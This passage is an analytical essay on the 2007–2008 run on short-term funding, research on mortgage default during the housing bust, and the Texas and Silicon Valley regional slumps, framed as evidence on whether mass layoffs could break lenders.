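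In August 2007, investors ran on asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt issued by special companies, known as programmes, that hold loans and securities and were mostly set up by banks. More than half of the debt they issued each day fell due within four days, so they constantly had to find new buyers, and investors started refusing. Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009) found in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* that the amount outstanding fell by $190 billion in August, almost 20%, and by another $160 billion by the end of the year. They count a programme as suffering a run if it sells no new debt in a week when at least a tenth of its existing debt falls due, and the run lasts until it sells some. Within weeks, about a third of all programmes were in a run, and few of them ever recovered.

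Some investors ran from anything that looked like a subprime holding. But Covitz and colleagues also compare two types of programme that held similar assets, about a quarter of them highly rated private mortgage securities. Investors ran from structured investment vehicles, which had no promise from a bank to cover all their short-term debt, but stayed with securities arbitrage programmes, which usually had one. The two types differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bank's promise, but it suggests that the promise mattered at least as much as the mortgages.

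Because of these promises, a bank might have to take over billions of dollars of its programmes' debt. It needed to keep cash for that, so it became reluctant to lend to other banks, even overnight. Banks also rescued funds that they had no legal duty to rescue. In August 2007, investors pulled about $10 billion out of a Credit Suisse money market fund that had bought CDOs and similar products, and the bank bought $5.7 billion of the fund's assets, according to passages of the inquiry's report quoted by Crane Data, a news service on money funds.

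### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, AIG and the Reserve Primary Fund

Bear Stearns had about $18 billion of cash and similar reserves on Monday 10 March 2008, and about $2 billion by Thursday evening. On Friday the New York Fed made an emergency loan to keep it out of bankruptcy, and on Sunday JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it. The Federal Reserve later lent $29 billion against Bear's mortgage assets to make the sale possible.

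Even lenders who held collateral had reason to run. If a borrower fails, a money market fund may be left for weeks with mortgage bonds it cannot sell, while its own investors expect their money back the same day and regulations limit how many slow-selling assets it may hold. It is easier for the fund not to renew the loan than to work out what the bonds are worth. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, find that money funds backed away from risky or illiquid collateral more than from particular borrowers.

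The rescue gave other financial firms about six months to strengthen their finances. The FCIC reports in its *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Report* that the biggest banks and the remaining investment banks used the time to raise new equity, but the investment banks still had Bear's weaknesses: high leverage, overnight funding and many mortgage securities that were hard to sell. It also reports that a Federal Reserve official told Bernanke that some large investors had already decided Lehman Brothers would fail and were only unsure when.

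On 7 September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guaranteed or owned a large part of American mortgages. Lehman had lost heavily on real estate and had to borrow tens or hundreds of billions of dollars each day to stay open. When its lenders stopped renewing their loans, it could not open for business on Monday 15 September, and it filed for bankruptcy. Whether the Federal Reserve could have saved Lehman is still disputed. Officials said Lehman didn't have enough good collateral for a loan, but critics who have examined its balance sheet disagree.

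The insurance group AIG was next. It had sold protection against losses on CDOs, under contracts that required it to hand over cash when the CDOs fell in price or its own credit rating fell, so it needed cash long before most of the losses had occurred. According to the FCIC, its insurance subsidiaries had plenty of assets, but their regulators restricted the parent company's use of them. Money funds no longer wanted even its short-term unsecured debt, and its repo lenders were pulling back too. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company.

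On the same day, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with more than $60 billion, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. It had held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1% of its assets. A bank could have absorbed that loss, but a money fund has no equity and promises investors a dollar for every dollar they put in. A wealthy parent company had rescued the Credit Suisse fund, but the Reserve Primary Fund had no such parent. Its investors eventually got back about 99 cents on the dollar, but nobody knew that in September. That week, investors took roughly $300 billion out of funds of the same type, even though most of those funds had lost nothing on Lehman.

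These funds were among the main buyers of companies' short-term debt. In Crane Data's excerpts from the inquiry's report, Bernanke describes how the damage from Lehman's debt spread to General Motors. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, John Mack, told the FCIC that his firm had faced a classic run on the bank. On 10 October the premium on three-month loans between banks reached 3.64 percentage points, more than 40 times its level in early 2007.

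### How much of the run was on repo

Gorton and Metrick call the crisis a run on repo. Their main evidence is a set of haircuts that a large, sound dealer faced when trading with similar dealers. These haircuts were zero in the first half of 2007, and the table shows how they changed afterwards.

| Collateral | Average haircut, second half of 2007 | Average haircut, 2008 and January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
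| Corporate bonds rated AA to AAA | 0% | 0.9% |
| Securities backed by car, credit-card or student loans, rated A to AAA | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Mortgage securities rated AA to AAA | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| CDOs rated AA to AAA | 8.3% | 53.5% |
| Subprime and other securities without a market price | 7.7% | 68.0% |
| Average of nine types | 3.9% | 27.2% |

The average haircut across the nine types peaked at close to 50% in late 2008. Gorton and Metrick give the example of a hypothetical $10 trillion repo market, in which a 20% haircut would leave borrowers $2 trillion short.

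The 50% figure gives every type of collateral the same weight, because nobody knew how much of each type was in use, and it counts any type that lenders refused altogether as a 100% haircut. Haircuts on good corporate bonds barely moved. ICMA, a trade association for the bond and repo markets, says that the calibration of Gorton and Metrick's model has "fundamental flaws". ICMA has an interest in the matter, because its members earn money from repo and the paper encouraged proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts.

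Krishnamurthy and colleagues' criticism is more damaging because they measured amounts of money. Before the crisis, money funds and securities lenders, the main sources of cash, financed only about 4% of private asset-backed securities through repo, while commercial paper financed 23%. From mid-2007 to mid-2009, short-term funding for these securities fell by $1.4 trillion. Commercial paper accounted for $662 billion of the fall and repo for $182 billion, and the rest came from funds and securities lenders that had owned the securities directly. The timing of the run on repo is also uncertain. Schroth, Suarez and Taylor date it from September 2007, but in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' data, repo against private securities kept growing until Bear Stearns collapsed.

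Repo still did more harm than its share of the total suggests, because the fall in repo hit a few firms especially hard, among them Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. There are also no good figures for repo between dealers, where Gorton and Metrick found the large rises in haircuts, or between dealers and hedge funds. The evidence supports a run on short-term debt in general, in which commercial paper was the biggest part and repo was the most dangerous part for investment banks.

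Gorton and Metrick's other main finding does not depend on the size of the repo market. They took 392 series of yields on securities and credit insurance and tested whether weekly changes moved with the subprime index or with the premium on loans between banks. The subprime index had no more significant links with the series than chance would produce. The bank premium had a significant positive link with about two thirds of the American securities unrelated to subprime, including bonds backed by student loans and credit cards. AAA bonds backed by car loans yielded slightly less than the standard interbank rate in early 2007 and 5 percentage points more at the worst point. Missed payments on car loans had not risen enough to explain that increase. Gorton and Metrick acknowledge that these are correlations, but the results are consistent with fear about the banks having spread the trouble further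 than the mortgages did.

### Panic or insolvency

Subprime losses were small compared with the damage from the crisis. If half of the $1.3 trillion of subprime loans had defaulted and lenders had lost half of each loan, the loss would have been about $325 billion, roughly 4% of what households had lost in the dot-com crash. In the 2007–2008 crisis, household wealth fell by nearly $11 trillion, according to the FCIC. Much of that came from falling house prices, which would have hurt even without a run, so comparing the $11 trillion with the $325 billion exaggerates the effect of the panic.

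The best evidence on how these securities performed comes from *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig. It finds that AAA-rated private mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. Those backed by subprime loans did better. In 2008, repo lenders had demanded an average haircut of 17% on highly rated mortgage securities. That may have been reasonable for an individual lender, because a haircut has to cover a possible fall in tomorrow's sale price rather than missed payments over the next five years. But a buyer at late-2008 prices who had no debts and could wait would have done well, as one would expect if panic caused much of the fall in prices.

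The banks could still have been unsound, because a 2.3% loss takes 69% of a firm's equity at leverage of 30 to 1 and 92% at 40 to 1. The average also leaves out the CDOs, which did as badly as the worked example suggests. *Collateral Damage* (2011), by Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams, estimated write-downs of $420 billion on $641 billion of CDOs built from such securities, or about 65%. Doubts about solvency were reasonable for Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and AIG, which had large exposures to CDOs, and for Lehman, which had property losses.

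The 2.3% figure is also difficult to use because Ospina and Uhlig measured how the securities performed with a government rescue. By 2013 the government had rescued the main banks, taken over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and pushed interest rates close to zero. Without these measures, house prices would probably have fallen further and more borrowers would have defaulted, so the AAA securities might have lost a good deal more.

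Most plausibly, a limited number of firms had real and possibly fatal losses, and their creditors could not tell which firms these were. Gorton and Metrick similarly argue that lenders pulled back from nearly everyone because they did not know where the subprime losses were. They describe the banking system as insolvent in the sense that it could not pay its short-term debts on demand, which is closer to what most economists would call illiquidity. Forced sales could then make a firm insolvent in the usual sense too.

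### What stopped it

Lending by the Federal Reserve slowed the run but did not end it. From March 2008, investment banks could borrow directly from the Fed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the dealers that relied most on repo backed by private securities became its heaviest borrowers. The loans replaced lost funding but could not provide a firm with new equity.

The government then began to guarantee private debts. On 19 September the Treasury promised to protect investors in money market funds, and withdrawals soon slowed. On 3 October Congress approved $700 billion, originally to buy bad mortgage assets. Buying them would have taken months, and nobody could agree on a price, so the Treasury bought shares in the banks instead. On 14 October it announced that it would invest $125 billion in nine of the largest. The same day, the deposit insurer offered to guarantee new bank debt,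 and later that month the Federal Reserve started buying commercial paper directly from the companies that issued it.

The premium on loans between banks peaked on 10 October, the last trading day before that week, and fell to 1.28 points by the end of the year. The timing suggests that capital and guarantees worked where loans alone had not. We can't tell from it which helped most, because they came almost together and European governments were announcing similar rescues. Confidence in the banks' solvency took longer to return. In the spring of 2009, regulators published the results of tests of how much each large bank could lose in a deeper recession, and the government was ready to supply any equity the banks lacked.

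### The job losses came later

House prices peaked in 2006, short-term funding began to fail in August 2007, and the recession started in December 2007. Unemployment was still below 5% when the run on commercial paper began. Payroll employment peaked in January 2008, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers had cut about 1.2 million jobs by August, the month before Lehman failed, and about 8.7 million by early 2010. Roughly six in seven of those losses came after August 2008, and more than half came in the seven months from September 2008 to March 2009. Unemployment did not reach 10% until October 2009.

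Gorton and Metrick found a similar pattern among employers. In 2007, the cost of insuring industrial companies' debt had little connection with the premium on loans between banks. In 2008, the two were significantly linked for three quarters of the industrial companies in their sample. By then, trouble among lenders was affecting businesses outside finance.

The 2007–2008 crisis unfolded in nearly the reverse order of the 2028 scenario, in which layoffs come first and lenders fail afterwards. It began at the third link in the chain, with losses too large for the firms holding them, and mass unemployment followed. The panic did not cause all of that unemployment. Indebted households were already cutting their spending as their homes lost value, and economists still disagree about how many job losses were due to those cuts and how many to the banks.

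## American homeowners, 2006–2012: job loss, falling prices and default

House prices in the United States fell from 2006 to 2011, leaving about one mortgage borrower in four in negative equity. Unemployment reached 10% during the same years, and defaults rose sharply. Lenders and officials could not easily tell whether people were defaulting mainly because their homes had lost value or because they had lost income. If lost income was the main cause, a future wave of layoffs could harm lenders even while house prices held steady, but it would do them little harm if the main cause was lost home value.

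### Why losing a home usually takes two kinds of trouble

In the double-trigger account of default, a borrower loses a home only when they have both lost income and fallen into negative equity. Suppose the family with the $400,000 mortgage loses its main salary, and that selling a home costs 6% of the price. If the home sells for $450,000, the family receives $423,000, enough to repay the loan and keep $23,000. If it sells for only $350,000, the family needs another $71,000 to clear the loan, which few people without a salary can find. Even at $420,000, slightly more than the loan, the family would be about $5,000 short after costs.

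A family that is underwater, owing, say, $400,000 on a home worth $350,000, can stay if it still has its income. *Negative Equity and Foreclosure* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2008) shows that continuing to pay often makes financial sense, even for someone with no attachment to the home and no fear of a bad credit record.

Suppose that keeping up the mortgage costs $4,000 a year more than renting a similar home. The owner sees a three in four chance that the home will be worth $6,000 more than the remaining loan in a year, and can default then if it isn't. The expected gain is therefore $4,500, a year from now. An owner whose savings earn 5% values that gain at $4,286 today, which is more than the $4,000 cost, and keeps paying. An owner who is already borrowing on a credit card at 20% values it at only $3,750 and defaults. The home and loan are the same, but the second owner needs cash now,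 and losing a job pushes people into that position.

Massachusetts had an earlier housing slump, in which prices fell by 22.7% between the summer of 1988 and the winter of 1993, during a recession that was especially severe in New England. Foote and colleagues used property deeds to follow people who had bought homes there since 1987, and estimated each owner's equity from the original loan and the change in prices in the owner's town. At the end of 1991, about 100,300 of these owners owed more than their homes were worth. Over the next three years, 6.4% of them lost their homes to foreclosure.

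The equity estimates are rough, because deeds do not show how much an owner has since repaid or borrowed. The 6.4% also leaves out people who fell behind but kept their homes, or who sold at a loss. Still, the great majority of underwater owners kept their homes through a bad recession. Foote and colleagues also predicted that between 6.9% and 8.0% of the state's underwater owners at the end of 2007 would lose their homes by the end of 2010. That forecast deserves less weight, because they assumed unemployment would stay at its late-2007 level.

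### How much job loss added

Researchers used to find only a weak link between unemployment and mortgage default. They didn't know whether individual borrowers had lost their jobs, so they used the unemployment rate of the borrower's state or county. But even where unemployment is 10%, nine workers in ten have a job, so the local rate is a poor indicator of whether a particular borrower is unemployed.

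Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, used a long-running national survey that tracks the same families' jobs, income, savings and mortgages. They studied 7,404 households with mortgages in 2009, 2011 and 2013, and counted a household as in default if it was at least two payments behind. The probability of default was about 5 percentage points higher when the head of the household had been out of work, roughly the effect of losing equity worth 35% of the home's value. If both partners had been out of work, the increase was about 8 points. In the same data, state unemployment rates were not correlated with default.

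A five-point effect is large when only about 3% of all the households were in default, but it also means that most unemployed owners kept paying. In an earlier draft, which covered 2009 and 2011, Gerardi and colleagues put the default rate at 10.1% for households whose head had recently been unemployed and 3.0% for the rest. If another 10% of borrowers had lost their jobs, a five-point effect would have raised the default rate among all borrowers by only half a percentage point.

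The draft also reports that 81% of households in serious trouble, with the head or spouse out of work and savings of less than one monthly payment, were up to date with the mortgage. Even among those who were also underwater, two thirds were still paying. They were presumably getting by on a partner's wages, unemployment benefits, credit cards or help from relatives. The survey probably understates default somewhat. Its default rates were lower than those in lenders' records, and because it recorded arrears on a single day, it would miss people who ran out of money a few months later.

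To separate the effects of income and equity, Gerardi and colleagues calculated how much each household would have left to live on after paying the mortgage. The table compares households that could pay without cutting their other spending with households that would have fallen below subsistence level if they paid.

| Size of loan | Default rate if the household could pay comfortably | Default rate if paying meant living below subsistence |
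|---|---|---|
| Less than 90% of the home's value | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| More than 90% of the home's value | About 4% | Nearly 20% |

Among households with a reasonable amount of equity, being unable to afford the payment raised the default rate more than tenfold, though from a very low level. Negative equity raised the rate much less among households that could afford to pay. Default was most common among households with both problems, as the double-trigger account predicts, but about four in five of them kept paying.

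College graduates defaulted at little more than a third of the rate of other households in these years. They headed 45% of the households in the survey but only 23% of those in default. The median household in default had an income of $60,000 and $518 in liquid savings, compared with $94,000 and more than $6,000 for the whole sample. Graduates must have defaulted less partly because they kept their jobs, an advantage they would lose in a wave of professional layoffs. Savings would help for a while, but $6,000 covers only a few months of payments on an ordinary mortgage.

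### Did people walk away from loans they could afford?

During the crisis, many commentators feared strategic default, in which homeowners with good jobs who owed more than their homes were worth would choose to stop paying and give up the homes. If it were common, a fall in house prices alone could cause mass defaults among well-paid people. In the published version of their paper, Gerardi and colleagues estimate that more than 38% of households in default could have paid without reducing their consumption. Earlier estimates put the strategic share of defaults in the recession at 30–70%.

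That number probably overstates how many people walked away. By the same test, a third of the defaulters with loans below 90% of the home's value could also afford to pay, though they had little to gain from walking away. So the test must be missing some kinds of financial trouble, such as a large bill or a recent pay cut.

*Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) uses data from JPMorgan Chase, which linked its current-account and mortgage-payment records for 3.2 million mortgages. Ganong and Noel studied about 139,000 borrowers who fell three payments behind between 2008 and 2015. About 87,000 of them still had equity in their homes. Since negative equity could not have been their reason for defaulting, Ganong and Noel assume that the cause was a "life event", such as a job loss, an illness or a divorce. The fall in these borrowers' income therefore shows how much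 income typically falls when a life event causes a default.

Over the year before default, the monthly income of defaulters with equity fell by an amount equal to 92.8% of their mortgage payment. For underwater defaulters, the fall was 87.1%. Among all underwater borrowers, most of whom kept paying, it was just 0.9%. If underwater defaulters had simply been walking away, their incomes should have looked like those of other underwater borrowers. Instead, they were nearly all the way to the other benchmark:

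(87.1 − 0.9) ÷ (92.8 − 0.9) = 94%

On this estimate, 94% of underwater defaults would not have happened without a life event, and only 6% were strategic. The strategic share was about 1% in 2010, when public worry about strategic default peaked. It was higher, about 13%, among borrowers who missed three payments in a row, as people who have decided to walk away would be expected to do. It also exceeded 10% among borrowers who owed more than twice what their homes were worth, but such borrowers were very rare. Ganong and Noel also reanalyzed the survey that Gerardi and colleagues had used, adding a comparison group, and again found little strategic default.

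Ganong and Noel then asked for how many of the 94% negative equity was also necessary. House prices always swing more in some cities than in others, partly because land or building permits are harder to get. When prices fall across a region, owners in those cities are more likely to end up underwater, whatever their own finances. Comparing cities in this way, Ganong and Noel estimate that negative equity raises the risk of default by 43%, which means that 100 of every 143 defaults by underwater owners would have happened without it.

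| Kind of default | What it took to make the borrower default | Share of underwater defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow | A life event alone | 70% |
| Double-trigger | A life event and negative equity together | 24% |
| Strategic | Negative equity alone | 6% |

The 70% is less certain than the 6% because it depends on the comparison between cities. A different approach, which Gupta and Hansman applied to an unusual type of adjustable-rate loan, gives a figure closer to 50%. "Life event" is also a broad category that covers every reason for default except negative equity, even a wish to qualify for easier loan terms. In the survey data, only about a fifth of households in default had an unemployed head on the day of the interview. Lost income was the main cause of default, but it includes more than layoffs.

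### What equity protected

If most underwater defaulters would have defaulted anyway, it seems odd that borrowers with plenty of equity so rarely defaulted. In the Chase records for 2011, the default rate was 8.7% for underwater borrowers, 3.2% for those with equity of up to 20% of the home's value, and 1.2% for those with more. Without the 30% of underwater defaults that depended on negative equity, the underwater group's default rate would still have been about 6%, five times that of the group with the most equity.

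The remaining gap arose largely because underwater borrowers were much more likely to have lost income, since jobs and house prices tend to fall in the same places. Fewer owners with high equity lost their income, and those who did could usually sell. Mass layoffs among such owners would remove the first advantage, but they could usually still sell. The 7.5% default rate that Gerardi and colleagues found among hard-pressed households with equity is therefore a better guide to that situation than 1.2%.

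Default also costs the lender much less when the owner has equity. Ganong and Noel count three missed payments as a default, whereas Foote and colleagues count only completed foreclosures. An owner with equity may miss three payments because finding a buyer takes months and banks seldom lend against a home to someone without a job. But the owner normally still has time to sell before a foreclosure is complete, and if not, the lender can recover most or all of its money from the home. When the owner is underwater, the lender takes a loss whatever the reason for the default. The 30% figure therefore understates the harm falling prices did to lenders, because they also increased losses on the other 70% of underwater defaults.

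### Prime borrowers lost more homes than subprime borrowers

Prime borrowers, who most resemble the professionals in Citrini's scenario, also lost their homes in large numbers. Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko followed borrowers of all kinds from 1997 to 2012. *The U.S. Foreclosure Crisis Was Not Just a Subprime Event* (NBER, 2015), a summary of their work, reports that twice as many prime as subprime borrowers lost their homes in that period. Subprime loans usually made up about 15% of the market and never more than 21%.

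Each subprime borrower was still more likely to lose their home, but there were far more prime borrowers. If 15% of borrowers were subprime and the rest prime, a subprime borrower's risk would have been nearly three times that of a prime borrower.

Even a prime borrower who bought at the peak in 2006 with 10% down owed more than the house was worth once prices had fallen by more than 10%. Gerardi, Shapiro and Willen (2009) used data on every home sale, mortgage and foreclosure in Massachusetts from 1989 to 2008. They attribute the state's wave of foreclosures after 2005 mainly to falling prices rather than to looser lending standards. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because easy lending had helped to push prices up.

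Most foreclosures came after 2008, when the worst of the panic had passed and the government was already backing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Prime borrowers' defaults therefore resulted mostly from the price collapse and the recession, and could have done little to start the run on the financial system. They support Citrini's claim that loans that are good when made can go bad later, but this happened on a large scale only after prices had fallen far more than the 8–11% in the memo.

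### Household debt or the panic?

Most indebted homeowners never defaulted, but many kept up their payments by spending less on everything else. Mian and Sufi argue in *What Explains High Unemployment?* (2012) that such cuts caused a large fraction of the job losses between 2007 and 2009. They say mortgages made the fall in house prices much more damaging because falling prices wiped out the equity of the most indebted owners, who often had few other assets and so cut their spending sharply.

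Mian, Sufi and Kamalesh Rao estimated in *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (2013) that people cut their spending by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lost, and by more in poor and heavily indebted areas. At that rate, Bernanke's figure of nearly $7 trillion in lost housing wealth implies a fall in spending of roughly $350–490 billion, or 2–3% of a year's national output. Losing a dollar of wages reduces spending much more. If workers spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn, as in Chen's model, losing $100 billion in wages reduces spending by as much as losing $1.2–1.7 trillion in housing wealth.

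The evidence on jobs comes from comparing counties. When indebted families stop eating out, nearby restaurants lose customers, but when they put off buying a car, the job losses occur wherever cars are made. If household debt caused the job losses, those in local services should have been worst in the most indebted counties, while those among makers of goods sold nationwide should have been about the same everywhere. Mian and Sufi found this pattern. The later, published version of their paper, *What Explains the 2007-2009 Drop in Employment?*, adds that neither the construction bust nor tighter credit explains the local losses. Counties with big housing losses also gained few jobs in industries that sell to the rest of the country, so laid-off waiters and shop assistants were not simply moving into factory work.

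Mian and Sufi extend their county results to the whole country by assuming that households divide their spending between local and nationally traded goods in fixed proportions. If debt reduces spending in local restaurants by 10%, it also reduces spending on cars by 10%, and the lost car jobs can be anywhere in the country. On that assumption, household debt accounts for almost 4 million lost jobs, about 65% of the total in their data.

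This last step is the weakest, because a comparison between counties can only detect effects that differed between them. If the panic of September 2008 made it harder for companies everywhere to borrow, it would have affected high-debt and low-debt counties equally, and the comparison would miss it. A nationwide credit squeeze would also produce job losses among manufacturers across the country, which Mian and Sufi attribute to indebted consumers.

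In *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (2018), Bernanke attributes the unusual depth of the slump mainly to the panic in short-term funding and securitisation, though he accepts that household debt probably contributed to the start of the recession and the slow recovery. He found that measures of the panic predicted monthly changes in the economy well, while measures of trouble in housing did much worse. But market prices react to bad news about the economy within hours, while house prices take months, so the panic measures were always likely to fit a sudden plunge better.

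His earlier comparison with the dot-com crash, when households lost more wealth but the recession was mild, fits the view that losses are dangerous when they fall on indebted banks. It fits Mian and Sufi's view equally well, because most of the shares belonged to wealthy people with little debt, who could lose a lot of money without changing how they lived.

The timing of the job losses fits Bernanke's explanation better. House prices had been falling for about two years when Lehman failed, but most of the job losses came soon after its failure. Gradual cuts in household spending do not easily explain such a sudden change. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich's *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions* (2014) also provides direct evidence, comparing firms by how badly the crisis had hurt their usual banks. Firms with weaker banks had more difficulty borrowing, and they cut more jobs. Chodorow-Reich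 estimates that the withdrawal of credit caused between a third and a half of the job losses at small and medium-sized firms in his sample in the year after Lehman's failure.

That estimate cannot simply be added to Mian and Sufi's, because the two effects overlapped. A restaurant could lose its customers and its credit line in the same month, and a worker who lost a job because of the panic might then have cut spending because of a mortgage. Household debt explains why the economy was already shrinking before Lehman failed and which places suffered most, while the panic best explains the collapse in the autumn and winter of 2008. When economists fit state and national figures in one model, household credit accounts for much of the difference between states but only a small part of the national fall in employment up to 2010. It mattered more after 2010, because families took years to pay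 down their debts and their weak spending held back the recovery long after the banks were safe.

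## Two regional job collapses: Texas in the 1980s and Silicon Valley after 2000

In two regional slumps, unlike in the crisis of 2007–2008, people lost income before lenders lost money, roughly as the AI argument requires. In Texas, employers cut jobs as oil prices fell, and hundreds of banks later failed. In Silicon Valley, about one job in six disappeared after the boom in technology shares ended, but banks in the western United States suffered little damage.

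### Oil, layoffs and empty houses in Texas

The average price of imported oil rose from $2.75 a barrel in January 1973 to $36.95 in April 1981. It then fell gradually, plunged after Saudi Arabia doubled its output in late 1985, and reached $10 in August 1986. The fullest account of the damage is *Banking Problems in the Southwest*, by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and paid for much of the clean-up.

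Layoffs started well before the crash. Houston employers laid off 160,000 people in 1982 and 1983, but builders kept building at a record pace. Residential building permits in the city rose 88% between 1980 and 1982, while they fell 17% nationally. Many people expected oil to recover, a 1981 tax law had made commercial property more profitable to own, and banks wanted somewhere else to lend as their oil loans went bad. By 1987 about 30% of the office space in Dallas and Houston was empty, up from about 10% in 1980.

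In 1986 Texas lost about 250,000 jobs, nearly 4% of the total. Oil-field workers were usually laid off first, followed by geologists and engineers, and then staff at motels, restaurants and shops. Construction had employed fewer than 7% of Texan workers but accounted for 40% of the losses. Unemployment in Houston rose from 7.4% in January to 10.5% in September. One estimate at the time was that the state lost 25,000 jobs for each $1 fall in the oil price. That was too high, since the price fell by at least $15, which would have meant at least 375,000 lost jobs.

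The median price of an existing home in Houston fell 23% between 1983 and 1988, from $79,900 to $61,800, while the national median rose 27%. At the start of 1987, one in six homes and apartments in the city was vacant. Forecasters expected more than 70,000 foreclosures there between 1984 and 1986. In Dallas, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported 797 foreclosure postings in September, more than twice the number a year earlier. The FDIC's history describes many Houston owners as simply walking away, but the city had both parts of the double trigger, and many of those owners had probably lost income as well.

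House prices had not boomed before the bust, at least by the standard of the FDIC's *U.S. Home Prices* (2005), which defines a boom as a 30% rise after inflation within three years. Houston's best three-year gain before the bust was 7%. The oil cities lost jobs and then residents. In 1987 the population of Odessa and Midland fell 5.4%, and that of Casper, Wyoming, fell nearly 7%. Each family that leaves puts a home on the market and removes a possible buyer. House prices in Casper fell by a third in five years.

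So if builders have put up too many homes and people move away, layoffs can lower home prices by more than a 20% down payment would cover, even where there was no bubble. After a fall like Houston's, the family with the $400,000 mortgage would own a home worth $385,000.

### Which loans broke the Texas banks

Between 1980 and 1989, 349 Texas banks failed and another 76 needed federal money to stay open, a total of 425, according to John O'Keefe's study for the FDIC (1990). The FDIC's later history gives the total as 425 in one place and 367 in another, but O'Keefe's breakdown supports the higher figure. The worst year was 1988, when 175 banks holding a quarter of the state's banking assets failed. By then the Texas economy had been recovering for about a year.

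Oil loans caused most of the early bank failures. The First National Bank of Midland had lent heavily for drilling and exploration, and it let customers value their own collateral. By 1983, borrowers had stopped paying on loans equal to about a quarter of the bank's assets. News of the losses started a run, and regulators closed the bank that October.

Commercial property caused most of the failures in the second, larger wave. Texas banks had raised construction and land loans from 3.5% of their assets in 1978 to 8.3% in 1984. While offices stood empty, the banks that later failed kept lending on finished buildings, which other kinds of lenders had traditionally financed. In Houston, Dallas and Oklahoma City, the banks that failed had put a much larger share of their money into commercial property than those that survived.

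Home loans did much less damage to the banks. At the median south-western bank they made up 7.6% of assets in 1985, when equity was about 8% of assets. If 15% of those home loans had ended in foreclosure and the bank had lost half the money on each, it would have lost 0.57% of its assets, or about 7% of its equity. Commercial and industrial loans, which included loans to oil producers, had reached 27.8% of Texas banks' assets in 1982. Losing a fifth of that money would have taken about two thirds of a typical bank's equity.

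The calculation covers only commercial banks. Savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages, also failed in large numbers, and Texas accounted for 29% of what the federal clean-up agency spent on them. But a 1982 law had allowed these lenders to expand into commercial property, and those in Texas did so aggressively, so a large part of their losses did not come from home mortgages. Mortgage insurers and federal housing programmes also bore part of the cost of the foreclosures.

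Only one of Texas's ten largest banking groups, Cullen/Frost of San Antonio, survived independently. The FDIC's history counts the other nine as failures, but the Dallas Fed's *Mergers and Federal Rescues Forged Largest Texas Banks* (1992) shows that two of them, Texas Commerce and Allied, sold themselves to banks in New York and Los Angeles without federal aid. In the early 1980s the nine held over 25% more equity, relative to their assets, than similar banks, but by 1987 they held a third less. First RepublicBank, the largest to fail, was formed by a merger of two weakened Dallas rivals. Depositors withdrew huge sums in early 1988, and the bank's rescue cost the FDIC almost $3.8 billion.

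Texas is therefore weaker evidence for a mortgage crisis than its foreclosures suggest. The fall in oil prices ruined business borrowers and put people out of work at the same time, and most of the banks' losses came from loans to the businesses. Layoffs added to those losses by emptying offices and shops. The closest parallel in Citrini's scenario is the damage to lenders that had financed software companies.

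### Silicon Valley loses one job in six

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Companies that had been selling shares to pay their staff could no longer raise money, and other businesses bought less equipment and software. Payroll employment in the San Jose area, the centre of Silicon Valley, fell from an average of about 1.04 million in 2000 to about 870,000 in 2003, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Local counts of the job losses varied widely. The planning newsletter CP&DR put them at about 100,000 in early 2003, while a report by San Jose's mayor, cited in eWeek, put them at 231,000 since the peak month of December 2000.

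The whole San Francisco Bay Area had lost 9.5% of its jobs by August 2003, compared with 2.0% nationally, according to the San Francisco Fed's *The Bay Area Economy* (2003). Information technology accounted for half of the losses. Employment in the sector fell by 34% overall and by 28% in software. The shock was severe for well-paid technical workers, but it also hit factory staff and, because business travel collapsed, hotel and airline workers.

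| | Texas | Silicon Valley and nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10.5% in Houston, September 1986 | 7.5% in Santa Clara County, end of 2002 |
| House prices | Down 23% in Houston, 1983–1988 | Down 7.5% in San Jose, May 2001–January 2002 |
| Empty office space | 31% in Houston, 1987 | About 25% in the South Bay, early 2003 |
| Bank failures | 425 in Texas, 1980–1989, including assisted banks | 1 in eleven western states, first half of 2002 |

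The office markets were in similar condition, but the housing markets were not. Zillow's *How the Bay Area Bounced Back From the Dot-Com Bust*, the source of the San Jose price figure, reports a fall of only 0.7% in San Francisco. US home values rose 3.3% over the same eight months.

There is little direct evidence on mortgage delinquency in San Jose, but the banks' records are reassuring. The FDIC's *Regional Outlook* (2002) reports that the typical share of loans past due at small San Francisco banks had more than doubled in a year, though from a very low level. Regulators gave poor ratings to fewer than 10% of western banks and savings institutions, compared with more than 40% around the 1990–91 recession. Ninety-one western institutions failed in the five years after that recession. Trouble could still have emerged after mid-2002, but no wave of failures followed, and no insured US bank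 failed in 2005 or 2006.

### Why the lenders escaped

Much of the money lost when Silicon Valley's young technology companies failed belonged to shareholders rather than lenders. The companies had raised it mainly from venture capital funds, which buy shares in new businesses, and then from the stock market. Texas drillers had relied on loans. Don Hughes, who ran one of the busiest drilling companies in neighbouring Oklahoma, remembered at least three bankers a week visiting to offer him loans for more rigs. He eventually handed over everything he had bought to a bank in Chicago.

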